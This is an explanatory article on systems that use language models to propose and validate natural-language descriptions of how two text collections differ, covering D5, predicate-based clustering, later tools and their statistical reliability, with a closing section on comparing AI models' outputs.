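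Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without constraints, GPT-3 often completed it with two claims at once, such as that one group is more positive while the other is ungrammatical. The validator could not test a double claim, or a claim about a whole group. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words like "group" from GPT-3's output and ended each completion at the first comma or full stop.

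The validator then compared pairs of texts, one from each collection. For the description "is more positive", it answered whether text A was more positive than text B, and then answered again with the two texts swapped. A description scored one point if the validator picked the text from the expected collection both times, half a point if it gave the same answer in both orders, and nothing if it picked the other text both times. Without the swap, a validator that always answered yes would give every description a perfect score instead of half a point.

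The validator tested each description on 400 random pairs, and the user saw the five with the highest average scores. Comparing two collections once took 48,000 validator answers. The sampling error can still be as much as 2.5 percentage points. With an error that size, the user can tell a description that scores 58% from a useless one at 50%, but not from one at 56%, so the order of the top five means little when their scores are close.

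The proposer and the validator compensated for each other's weaknesses. The proposer, GPT-3, generated descriptions from only ten texts, and it sometimes picked out a detail of just one of them, such as the word "turned" in a sentence about the weather. The validator, UnifiedQA, did not generate descriptions but could test whether that detail occurred more widely.

In one case, the system corrected the researchers' own understanding of a dataset. Several studies had used the dataset, SUBJ, to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" sentences as film plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and confirmed that the sentences came from those two sources.

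### Making the training data

Neither model had learned its role in this system, and no suitable training examples existed. Zhong and colleagues made some by starting with descriptions and producing texts to fit them.

Zhong and colleagues wrote ten descriptions, had GPT-3 suggest more in the same style, and ended up with 302. Some were simple, such as "loves school", and others more complex, such as "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote 15 texts to fit each description, with certain words banned so that it would not just repeat the description. Matching "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot" with "loves school" takes some understanding, whereas "I love school" would have taught the models little.

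The models also needed texts that did not fit the description. For most descriptions, such as "talks about microwaves", Zhong and colleagues used texts that GPT-3 had written for other descriptions, since few of those would fit by chance. But a text written for another description may well be in the past tense, so for "uses past tense" they added the contrasting description "uses future tense" and used its texts as the counterexamples.

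GPT-3's texts did not always match the description, so three crowd workers judged each text and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. If fewer than five texts for a description passed, the researchers wrote more themselves.

The same material trained both models. The proposer received five texts that fit a description and five that did not, and learned to produce the description. The validator received a description and two texts, and learned to pick the text that fit better. The crowd workers behind the training data answered only the easier question and never had to judge a claim about a whole collection. For 76% of the 54 test tasks, the top five descriptions from the best version of the system included one close to a human-written description.

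### Validity and pairwise accuracy

The validity score is how much more often a predicate is true in one collection than in the other. For a predicate h and collections A and B, it is

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

where T(h, x) is how certain it is that h is true of text x, from 0 to 1. If T comes from people, V is human validity. If it comes from a model, V is estimated validity. With plain yes-or-no answers, the averages are just percentages, so 40% and 24% give a validity of 0.16.

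The 2022 system instead ranked descriptions by what Zhong and colleagues call classification accuracy, or pairwise accuracy. This is how often the description correctly tells which of two texts came from which collection, when one comes from each. For the legroom example, the possible pairs are:

| Rouge's review | Air Canada's review | Share of pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions it | Does not | 0.40 × 0.76 = 30.4% | 1 |
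| Mentions it | Mentions it | 0.40 × 0.24 = 9.6% | ½ |
| Does not | Does not | 0.60 × 0.76 = 45.6% | ½ |
| Does not | Mentions it | 0.60 × 0.24 = 14.4% | 0 |

The ties make up 55.2% of the pairs and contribute half of that, or 27.6 points. Adding the 30.4 points from the first row gives a pairwise accuracy of 0.58. If a and b are the shares for which the predicate is true in the two collections, the general result is

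accuracy = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2 = (1 + V)/2

So for yes-or-no predicates, ranking by validity and ranking by pairwise accuracy give the same order. Pairwise accuracy measures how well one predicate identifies the source of one review, so a predicate can be useful even if its accuracy is 0.58, only slightly better than chance. An airline, for example, would want to know that complaints about legroom are two-thirds more common on its subsidiary.

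Pairwise accuracy and validity can give different results when a property has degrees. Suppose every text in A has 30 words and every text in B has 25. "Is longer" then has a pairwise accuracy of 1, while "has more than 20 words" is true of every text and has a validity of 0. The formula relating the two measures also fails when raters give graded answers, because a pair of texts rated 0.75 and 0.5 counts as much toward accuracy as a pair rated 1 and 0 but adds much less to the difference in averages. For news headlines from 2020 compared with 2019, the predicate "discusses coronavirus-related topics" had a human validity of 0.21. The formula would give an accuracy of about 0.6, but the accuracy calculated from the ratings was 0.65.

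The same validity score can also describe very different situations. It is 0.16 for shares of 40% and 24%, but also for 16% and zero, where a single mention would identify the source. Differences in rare features get low scores even when they matter. If 2% of patients on one drug mention paranoia and 0.1% on another, mentions are 20 times as common with the first drug, but the validity is only 0.019. A system that shows only the highest scores could leave this difference out and show bland differences in wording instead.

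### Telling the system what the user wants to know

The 2022 system looked for any difference, and the most obvious one is often useless. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues therefore built D5, a version that also takes the user's goal (*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, 2023). They collected 675 pairs of text collections to try it on, including the airline reviews. Each goal covered where the texts came from, how the two collections differed by design, who the user was and what that user wanted to understand.

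A teacher might compare high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style. The description "achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1, because the teacher sorted the essays by score, but the teacher learns nothing from it. Zhong and colleagues therefore added relevance as a second criterion, scored from 0 to 2. For this goal, "write in first person" gets 2 because it is about style, "use the word 'I'" gets 1 because it relates to style only indirectly, and "argue for abortion" gets 0.

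People or models can score relevance, but D5 does not filter predicates by that score. The goal affects only which predicates the proposer suggests. Three of the researchers rated suggestions without knowing which version had produced them, and they gave a relevance score of 2 to 79% of the suggestions made with the goal, compared with 52% of those made without it. Crowd workers also preferred the suggestions made with the goal, but by a much smaller margin.

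D5 works as follows:

1. It splits each collection at random into an exploration half and a validation half, and works only with the exploration half.
2. It picks up to 25 texts from each side, again favouring those that best reveal which collection they came from. It also balances the choice so that no single word is much more common on one side, because simple software can already find differences like "uses the word 'hey'".
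3. It gives these texts and the goal to GPT-3, which writes a list of predicates. D5 repeats this with other texts until it has 60.
4. It rewrites comparisons as statements about one text. "Is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang", because a single text cannot be more likely to include slang.
5. The validator judges each predicate on the exploration texts, and D5 discards any whose difference fails a significance test at p = 0.001.
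6. It repeats the search in the other direction, for predicates that are more often true of the second collection.

The rewriting step misses some problems. When D5 compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta, GPT-3 suggested the predicate "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Hardly any review of Delta could satisfy that, even if Delta's staff were just as rude, so the predicate would appear valid because it names the airline. The right predicate to test is "mentions staff being unfriendly and unhelpful".

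D5's validator was Flan-T5, a Google language model that Zhong and colleagues trained further on 3,138 pairs of a predicate and a text. Three crowd workers rated each pair on a scale from "certainly yes" (1) to "certainly no" (0). The instructions warned against judging by general impression. For example, a review that praises the staff and calls the flight enjoyable does not mention a good breakfast, even though people who liked the breakfast often write such reviews. Raters could also answer "confusing", which counted as two ratings of 0.5, so two answers of "certainly yes" and one of "confusing" averaged 0.75. For each problem, Zhong and colleagues used a version of the validator trained without that problem's ratings.

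The significance test limits how many predicates pass by luck. If all 120 predicates for a problem were useless, the chance of at least one passing would be about 11%. However, the test uses the same half of the texts that the predicates were generated from, so it is not fully independent. The effect is probably small, because ten prompts with 25 texts a side cover only about 250 of some 8,500 texts. Even small differences pass with that many texts, which is a bigger limitation. If a predicate is true of about 30% of the texts, a difference of a little over two percentage points is enough.

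The test also treats the validator's answers as correct, so a validator that makes the same kind of mistake on thousands of texts can produce a highly significant result. This is why Zhong and colleagues kept the validation half for human raters. The raters put the legroom predicate's validity at 0.16, while the validator had estimated 0.38. Human ratings for 21 predicates cost about $1,500. At that rate, checking all 3,296 predicates D5 reported would have cost about $235,000.

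### Using predicates inside statistical models

Many questions about texts don't involve comparing two collections. A company might want to sort its customers' messages into groups, or find out how they change over a year. Standard methods can do this, but their results are hard to interpret. These methods usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning, and describe each group by another such list. Topic models, an older method, give a list of typical words instead. For one group of requests to ChatGPT, the words included "ar", "prompt", "description" and "detailed". The requests turned out to be for help writing prompts for an image generator.

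*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced some of the numbers in such models with predicates. The resulting model described a group of similar requests as "requesting graphic design prompts". A person can easily check whether a message fits that description, but not whether it fits a list of 768 numbers.

The basic building block gives each text a probability that depends on which predicates are true of it:

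p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

Here φ₁(x) is 1 if the first predicate is true of text x and 0 if it is not, and w₁ is that predicate's weight. Zhong and colleagues use the example of "is in English" with a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" with a weight of 3. Suppose a collection has just four texts, one of each kind:

| Text | Sum of weights | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| French, about sport | 3 | 94.6% |
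| French, about art | 0 | 4.7% |
| English, about sport | −2 | 0.6% |
| English, about art | −5 | 0.03% |

The two predicates and their weights therefore describe a source that mostly produces texts about sport in languages other than English. Zhong and colleagues used weighted predicates like these in three kinds of model.

In clustering, each group has one predicate, and every text that satisfies it is equally likely. If a predicate is true of 128 out of 2,048 texts, each of those texts has a probability of 1/128 instead of 1/2,048. Predicates that pick out a sizeable but distinct group therefore improve the model's fit, while a predicate that is true of every text does not. Texts that fit no other group go into a background group that covers the whole collection.

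In a time series, the weights change over time, and a penalty discourages sudden jumps. A rising weight on "asks about flu symptoms" would show that such questions were becoming more common. In classification, the model uses the yes-or-no answers to predict a label, such as whether a news story is fake. Each weight shows how strongly a predicate points to that label after accounting for the other predicates.

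### Searching with numbers and returning to words

Finding the best weights is routine, but finding the best predicates is harder because a predicate such as "is about sport" can't be changed by 1% to see whether the model improves. Zhong and colleagues therefore use a continuous relaxation, which temporarily replaces each predicate with a list of numbers as long as the embeddings. Multiplying this list by a text's embedding, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score that stands in for the yes-or-no answer. Gradient descent can then repeatedly adjust every number slightly in the direction that improves the model's fit.

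To put the result into words, the system sorts a sample of texts by their scores and prompts a language model to describe the kind of text that tends to appear near the top. Suppose a match report scores 0.8, an article about Olympic tickets 0.5, an election report 0.1 and a recipe 0. The language model might return "is about sport" and "describes a competition". A second model then checks whether each description is true of each text. "Describes a competition" is also true of the low-scoring election report, so it matches the scores less well, and the system chooses "is about sport".

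The system then improves the whole set. It finds the predicate whose removal would do the least harm, runs the numerical search again for a replacement, and tests the five most promising suggestions. Zhong and colleagues repeated this ten times. On five collections with known topics, the resulting groups matched those topics much better than groups based on topics a language model listed after reading some of the texts. Both the numerical search and the repeated refinement contributed to the improvement.

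One of these collections, DBPedia, describes things in 14 categories. The system found "schools" and "film" almost exactly. It also proposed "a specific species of plant or animal", which covered about 14% of the texts, while the official categories "plant" and "animal" each cover 7%. Judged against the official categories, this predicate is only partly right, but many people would find the group sensible. A person could confirm that each text in it describes a plant or an animal, but whether the two belong together depends on what the user wants the groups for.

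The method is slow because a language model has to judge every candidate predicate on every text. Running ten rounds of five candidates on 2,048 texts takes at least 100,000 judgements. Zhong and colleagues also found that some of the predicates were redundant.

### What later systems changed

Language models can now read far more than ten texts at once and propose useful descriptions without special training, but designers still put only part of a collection into each prompt. *VibeCheck* (2024), which compares the answers of different language models, uses 20 examples per round in batches of five and repeats the search over three rounds. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues typically show the proposer 20 pairs of responses. Designers can use the extra room in the prompt for whole responses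 instead of single sentences.

Some systems reorder the steps so that they can find patterns a small sample might miss. StringSight, another tool for comparing language models, first has a model note the properties of individual responses, then groups similar properties and measures how important each group is. Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each text by a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes a version by Movva and colleagues that uses ordinary statistics to find the features that best separate the collections. A language model then reads texts with and without each feature and names it.

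The name a system gives a property can be wrong, so checking individual texts still helps. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a model to judge whether each text has the named property, answering no when unsure, and a difference of more than 1% counts as valid. That threshold is reasonable for a statement about those particular texts. But if someone generalises from 1,000 texts a side and the property occurs in about 30% of them, chance alone would produce a difference that large, in the expected direction, nearly a third of the time. For comparing language models, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that proposing differences with a language model and using an autoencoder worked about equally well overall, with different strengths.

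Some systems now use stricter tests. Pope and colleagues test each description on responses to prompts the proposer has not seen, whereas D5's filter reused the exploration half of the data. A judge model is given one response at a time, without its source, and scores how well it matches each side of the description. Pope and colleagues then correct for the number of descriptions tested, so that on average no more than 5% of those they report should be false alarms. This correction matters more as systems propose more candidates, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends proposing them on a large scale.

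The proposer cannot learn from texts that are set aside for testing. *Large Language Models for Statistical Inference* (2025) avoids this waste by generating material from one half of the texts and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves and combining the results. However, its test compares the probability that a language model assigns to each text in the two settings. The result can show that two collections differ, but it does not give a description that a person could check by reading a few texts.

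Another change is to compare texts that are similar in other respects, such as reviews of flights of similar length. Suppose half of all reviews of long flights mention legroom and a tenth of reviews of short flights do, regardless of airline. If three-quarters of one airline's reviews are about long flights and only a quarter of another's are, then 40% of the first airline's reviews mention legroom and 20% of the second's do. The predicate "mentions legroom" has a validity of 0.20, and every rater could confirm it text by text, but the airlines' seats may be identical.

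Xu and colleagues let the researcher name such background factors in advance. One of their methods subtracts the average for each group, such as long flights, so that only differences within groups remain. In the airline example, this would remove the difference in legroom. The method then gives rare groups more weight so that common ones do not dominate the result. It fails if a difference reverses between groups, for example if one airline is worse on long flights and the other is worse on short ones. For such cases, a second method lets each feature have a different effect in each group. Simply telling a language model about the background factors was much less effective in their tests with rare groups. Pope and colleagues instead control for background by giving both language models the same prompts.

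*What's the Difference?* (2025) automatically extracts descriptions of how two sets of AI outputs differ, and a person, rather than a model, then analyses them. This gives the person more freedom to investigate anything odd, but also more to read.

Stronger models do not guarantee that a system will propose the right descriptions. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tested DiscoPER, a system that repeatedly proposes and tests hypotheses about a dataset, on data with nine known patterns. It found eight with Claude Sonnet 4.5, four with Claude Opus 4.6, and three with GPT-5.4. Opus had a slightly higher share of its hypotheses confirmed than Sonnet (76.5% compared with 72.7%), so someone who looked only at that share would have preferred the version that missed more than half of the patterns. Nine patterns are too few to rank the models, but any system of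 this kind can miss true descriptions, and a person who reads texts one by one to catch false descriptions cannot find out which true ones the system never proposed.

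## How far the descriptions can be trusted

Researchers need pairs of text collections whose differences they already know to find out which true descriptions a system misses. Zhong and colleagues tested their 2022 system on 54 such pairs. Each pair came from a dataset in which people had sorted texts into two classes and described one of them, for example as "is sports related". The researchers gave the system the texts without the description, and it returned its top five guesses. They then compared the guesses with the human description, without knowing which version of the system had produced them. A version succeeded on a pair if any of its five guesses meant the same or nearly the same as the human description.

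| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no extra training, no validator | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| With the validator | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| With the validator and extra training | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| With both and a larger GPT-3 | 31 | 10 | 76% |

Three changes therefore contributed to the rise from 7% to 76%. Memorisation explains little of the rise, since a version that could only repeat descriptions from the training data succeeded on 19% of the tasks.

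Allowing five guesses makes the system look more reliable than it is, because someone with an unfamiliar collection would not know which of the five to believe. The top guess was right or close on 59% of the tasks, and had the same meaning as the human description on only 24%. Some wrong guesses named something that tends to occur alongside the right answer. For example, the best guess for messages about people who needed shelter was "is about earthquake".

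The test was also too harsh in one respect. For SUBJ, the dataset of film reviews and plot summaries, the system's descriptions were more accurate than the human ones, but they count as two of its six complete failures because they did not match the human ones. Counting them as correct would raise the success rate to 80%.

Zhong and colleagues also compared the system with a person. They sorted about 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia into 64 clusters and picked ten clusters at random. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description, then read the system's top five descriptions and chose the best. Based on crowd workers' judgements, the system's descriptions had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.80 and the researcher's had 0.77. The system's score relied on a person choosing its best description, and the researcher had read only 20 sentences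 per cluster. With ten clusters, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The system could probably save an expert some reading, but an expert who spent longer on each cluster might well do better.

### Planted differences

To test D5, the version that takes the user's goal into account, Zhong and colleagues needed problems in which the most obvious difference between two collections of texts is the wrong answer. They had language models write the texts for 300 such problems. In a typical problem, the first collection is entirely in English and mostly about sport, while the second is entirely in French and mostly about art. The goal asks how the topics differ, so "is in English" is true but useless. D5 gave one answer per problem, and another language model, Claude, judged whether it meant the same as the planted difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

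| Proposer | No goal, no validator | Goal only | Validator only | Goal and validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 27 |

D5 works best with both the goal and the validator. Without the goal, the proposer is likely to generate "is in English", which the validator then ranks highly because it separates the two collections perfectly. D5 picks one of the proposer's descriptions at random if it has no validator.

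Even 27% looks low, especially since each collection held only ten texts, so the amount of reading was hardly the obstacle. Strict scoring explains part of the low result. Some planted topics were as narrow as sports teams recruiting athletes, and the answer "is about sports" would count only as related. If related answers also count, GPT-4 scores 53% with the goal and validator and 24% with neither. On New York Times articles with nine broad topics and ten locations, GPT-4 with the goal and validator found the exact answer 55% of the time.

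The goal also helped with real collections. In a sample of 400 suggestions, it raised the share that researchers rated fully relevant from 52% to 79% and cut the share they rated irrelevant from 32% to 12%. The three raters agreed only moderately with one another, but each one's ratings clearly favoured using the goal. Crowd workers' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.10, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4's. Crowd workers can tell whether a review mentions legroom, but they seem to be poor substitutes for the user in judging whether legroom matters to the user's question.

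### From 3,296 descriptions to 13

On the real collections, D5 reported 3,296 descriptions. People checked 21 against held-out texts, and 13 held up. Zhong and colleagues picked the 21 by hand, looking for descriptions that were fully relevant, represented typical uses, required no expert knowledge, and were likely to reach statistical significance with fewer than 200 texts. The 62% success rate is therefore probably higher than a random sample would have given.

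The eight that dropped out may still be true. Zhong and colleagues chose sample sizes large enough to confirm a difference as big as the validator had estimated. If the real difference was half that size, it would have passed their test only about 40% of the time. The 13 descriptions that passed can be trusted fairly well as a group, because they corrected for the number of tests so that, on average, fewer than 10% of the descriptions that passed would be false. But nobody knows what share of the other 3,275 are true. Checking a random 100 of them would have given a reasonable estimate and cost about $7,000 at the same price per description.

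### Human and estimated validity

For the 13 survivors, Zhong and colleagues published both the human validity and the validator's estimate. The table shortens some of the predicates.

| Predicate | More often true of | Human | Estimated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| discusses coronavirus | headlines from 2020 than from 2019 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| mentions children or family | women's happy moments than men's | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
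| uses positive language | one language model's errors than another's | 0.12 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| calls illegal immigrants criminals | Trump's speeches than Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches than Trump's | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| mentions lack of legroom | Air Canada Rouge's reviews than Air Canada's | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| references pop culture | one Wikipedia cluster than other texts | 0.21 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
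| references violence | lyrics from the 1980s than from the 1970s | 0.06 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| involves physical activity | one language dataset than another | 0.13 | 0.37 | 2.8 |
| has an informal tone | one language model's errors than another's | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| mentions disasters and crimes | headlines from 2010 than from 2014 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| contains business keywords | bots' tweets than people's | 0.08 | 0.35 | 4.4 |
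| uses vivid imagery | one cluster of poems than other poems | 0.09 | 0.45 | 5.0 |

The validator's estimate is higher than the human figure in all 13 cases, and two to three times as high in nine of them. Sampling error could explain the gap for coronavirus, which is about one standard error, but not the gap for legroom, which is more than four. The validator's ranking of predicates is more trustworthy than the size of its scores, because the predicates it rates highly are usually rated highly by people too (rank correlation 0.71).

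The validator made mistakes, but mistakes that were equally common in both collections would have lowered its estimates of the differences between them. If it misses 10% of the reviews that mention legroom and wrongly flags 10% of the reviews that don't mention it, whichever airline they are about, every difference shrinks by a fifth. The validator can exaggerate a difference only if it makes mistakes at different rates in the two collections. This could happen if it flags any review that complains about a cramped or uncomfortable flight, and one airline gets more of those complaints.

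The human scores may also be too low, more likely because raters hedged than because they clicked at random. Random clicking would shrink every difference, but 58% of the legroom ratings would have had to be random to explain that gap, and the workers had passed a test with at most one mistake in eight questions. Hedging could have a large effect, since raters who only answered "likely yes" or "likely no" on D5's scale would halve every difference. People probably hedge more about vivid imagery than about coronavirus, which fits the pattern in the table. However, the validator was trained on ratings on the same scale, so it should have learned to give hedged answers too.

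Choosing predicates that were likely to reach significance favoured those that the validator overrated, so the typical gap among all 3,296 may be smaller. Among the 21, the gap was probably larger than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the eight that did worst with human raters.

### What a p-value does not cover

The legroom difference has a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ when calculated from the validator's answers and about 0.001 from the human ratings. The first figure means only that the validator's yeses are more common for one airline than chance would explain. It does not measure whether those yeses are correct, so a user could mistake it for overwhelming proof.

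Suppose 20% of the reviews of each of two airlines mention legroom, so the true validity is zero. Another 30% of the first airline's reviews and 10% of the second's complain about hard seats, and the validator wrongly counts these as mentioning legroom. It therefore reports 50% and 30%, an estimated validity of 0.20. That estimate is about three standard errors from zero with 100 reviews per airline, and 27 with 8,500. Reading more reviews reduces the sampling error but not the error from misclassifying complaints about hard seats.

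According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a statistically significant difference based on a model's labels can have the wrong size or the wrong direction compared with the one based on the true labels. D5's figures suggest errors of size. A wrong direction would be worse, since an airline might then fix the seats on the wrong planes.

The remedy is to have people rate some of the texts, and Zhong and colleagues suggest using the validator's answers to choose which ones. If 2% of patients mention paranoia, a random sample of 200 reports will contain only about four mentions. Raters would learn more by rating many of the reports that the validator flagged and a smaller sample of the rest, then weighting the results to match the whole collection. They need to read some unflagged reports to find what the validator misses.

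### Four objections

Predicates can mean different things to different readers. For example, readers may disagree about whether "I woke up this morning" fits the predicate "mentions people". Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model reword such predicates, in this case as "mentions one or more humans". That works when the user does not mind which meaning the system picks. Rewording does not settle what counts as offensive, because people from different social backgrounds disagree about that even when they understand the word. Reporting each group's ratings separately would be more honest than averaging them.

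Some predicates also require expertise. Only a lawyer can reliably judge whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", and Zhong and colleagues think it takes medical training to judge whether a report of drug use mentions psychedelics. Indirect supervision does not make these questions easy enough for non-experts to answer alone, though an expert could still rate 200 texts much faster than 17,000. D5's human check avoided such predicates, so its results may not apply to law or medicine.

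People may also wrongly infer a cause from a valid description. Women mentioned children or family more often than men when describing happy moments, but this doesn't show that family matters more to their happiness. Women might mention all kinds of people more often, which the system could test by adding "mentions friends" or "mentions colleagues". The raters could also contribute to the difference if they associate women's activities with family and interpret the texts accordingly.

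An experiment provides better evidence of cause. After their 2022 system reported that the spam in a well-known dataset contained more hyperlinks, Zhong and colleagues gave ten of their own research messages, all containing links, to a spam filter trained on that dataset. The filter marked all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. This is convincing evidence that links drove the filter's decisions. Ten messages were enough because the researchers changed only the links.

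The last objection is that lists of descriptions are repetitive and incomplete. For one set of airline reviews, D5 listed complaints about rude, unprofessional staff and complaints about rude, unhelpful staff as separate findings. Its validity score does not penalise this, since both can be true. Repetition is mostly a nuisance, and users can spot it by reading the list, but omissions are harder to notice. One partial check is whether a model can tell the collections apart in ways the descriptions do not explain. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025), a language model assigned 86% of held-out texts to the right group, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. If sorting the same texts using only the descriptions were much less accurate, the list would probably be missing something, although the check would not show what.

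### What newer systems get right

GPT-3 and Flan-T5, the models behind D5, are now very old. Later studies mostly measure how well a system recovers known categories, using a score called F1 that combines precision (the share of the texts a predicate picks out that belong to the category) and recall (the share of the category's texts that the predicate picks out). A perfect match scores 1. The predicate "a specific species of plant or animal" picks out nearly every text about plants, but only half of the texts it picks out are about plants, so its F1 for that category is about 0.67.

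Zhong and colleagues used this score for their 2024 statistical models with predicates, and compared those models with a language model that simply read some of the texts and listed predicates.

| Task | Language model alone | Statistical model with predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (five collections) | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Changes over time (four collections) | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Classification (one collection) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

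Clustering scores ranged from 0.86 for news stories with four topics to 0.45 for US congressional bills with 21. Shuffling the texts in the time series cut the score from 0.64 to 0.47, which suggests the method uses information about when each text appeared.

A description can have a high F1 without being right in every sense. In DBPedia, one of the five collections, the system proposed "sports" for a category officially called "athlete", with an F1 of 0.98. Nearly every text about sport in that collection is about an athlete, so checking the texts one by one could hardly show which word is better. An article about a stadium would show the difference, because it would fit "sports" but not "athlete". "Subjective" and "film review" were similarly hard to tell apart in the SUBJ dataset.

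*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems could find the topics behind a single yes-or-no label, where an article got a yes if it belonged to any of several topics. The paper's own system, HypotheSAEs, scored between 0.47 and 0.67 on three versions of this test, while the 2024 system scored between 0.15 and 0.32. The gap may overstate the progress, because the developers of HypotheSAEs ran the comparison and the task differs from those the 2024 system was originally tested on. On the version that used congressional bills, BERTopic, an inexpensive topic model that uses a language model only to name its topics, scored 0.65, almost as high as HypotheSAEs' 0.67.

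HypotheSAEs is also much faster and cheaper. On speeches from the US Congress, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with 15 hours and $70 for the 2024 system, even though it used more than five times as many speeches.

Movva and colleagues also measured repetition. They put all 20 descriptions from a system into one statistical model and counted how many still helped to predict the outcome on held-out texts. A description that only rephrases another adds little and tends to fail this test. Across news headlines, restaurant reviews and the speeches, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 descriptions passed, compared with 24 for the 2024 system. Phrase lists from previous research distinguished Republican from Democratic speeches with an accuracy of 0.61, measured on pairs with one speech from each party. Adding 33 of HypotheSAEs' descriptions raised this to 0.74. One description, "criticizes oil companies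 or oil industry practices", includes the speaker's attitude, which is missing from the listed phrase "oil companies".

These tests use held-out texts, which guards against descriptions that fit only the texts used to produce them. But GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, labeled which descriptions were true of which texts. It also helped choose the wording of the descriptions, so the same errors in interpreting them could have affected both steps. It is a better model than Flan-T5 and probably agrees with people more often, but confirming that would require human ratings.

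The headline results also show how hard it is to identify causes. The website Upworthy had randomly shown visitors one of two headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks were due to the headlines. Headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so an editor who wanted to know whether the question itself put people off would have to test headlines that were otherwise the same.

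Xu and colleagues tested how well systems find differences within groups that a researcher cares about when larger differences elsewhere obscure them. In a well-known example they recount, talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although the parks are not a particularly partisan issue. For their 2026 benchmark, they built pairs of collections from summaries of congressional bills. The researcher wants to know how the collections differ within three social-policy topics, which become steadily rarer in one collection of each pair. The table gives the F1 scores.

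| Share of social policy in the first collection | GPT-4.1, told the topics | Autoencoder, not told | Autoencoder with correction for topic | GPT-4.1, shown the exact contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 35% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

In the hardest version, a language model given each text's topic did worse than one that scored 0.23 by describing an arbitrary split of the texts. Topic information did not consistently help even with the newer GPT-5.4. The statistical correction did help, and its scores hardly depended on how rare the topics were.

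On real data, the benefit was smaller and less certain. In one collection, transcripts of maths lessons, the system looked for what distinguishes teachers who respond well to pupils' mistakes. Without the correction, it reported differences in classroom management, such as language that enforces compliance, whereas with the correction it reported that these teachers had pupils explain concepts to one another. Experts rated how helpful the descriptions were for these lessons and for a set of congressional speeches. Descriptions found only with the correction averaged 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for those found only without it, but there were just five descriptions of each kind and two experts per collection. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method cannot discover which background factors matter, so a researcher who had never thought of classroom management would not have known to correct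 for it.

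## Using text summaries to examine AI models

A language model's answers are also a text collection, so the same methods can describe how two models differ, what people use a model for, or what it did during a long task. These descriptions can reveal things that ordinary tests miss, because such tests measure only what their designers thought to look for. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, up from 0.7% in the older one, a change nobody had documented.

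### What people count as a difference

A model can answer the same request in many ways, so one answer from each of two models reveals little about how they differ. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers about how they compare whole sets of answers. The researchers often talked about how diverse the answers were, but had no common unit for measuring diversity. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and she wondered whether that made the stories similar. Others focused on tone, the typical answer, or outliers, which they considered especially important for safety.

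Reif and colleagues then showed crowd workers short descriptions of monsters and places for a game, either as a plain list or as a graph that merges shared wording and branches where the texts differ. The table covers people who used both displays.

| Task | People | More accurate display | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 36 | Graph | 12 |
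| Answer questions about one set of 20 texts | 26 | List | 6 |
| Find specific differences between two sets of 20 | 40 | List | 10 |

The graph gave people a better overall impression, but they did better on details when they read the texts themselves. Reading would probably lose this advantage with thousands of texts, because it was easy to read only twenty short ones. Any tool that summarises so much text also has to determine for the user whether Joe and Fido count as a similarity.

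### Traits that separate two models

*So What's the Vibe?*, a doctoral thesis by Dunlap (2026), describes VibeCheck, a system that compares two models' answers to the same prompts along scales such as "formal to friendly", which Dunlap calls vibes. GPT-4o proposes the scales after reading some of the answers. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it changes with the order.

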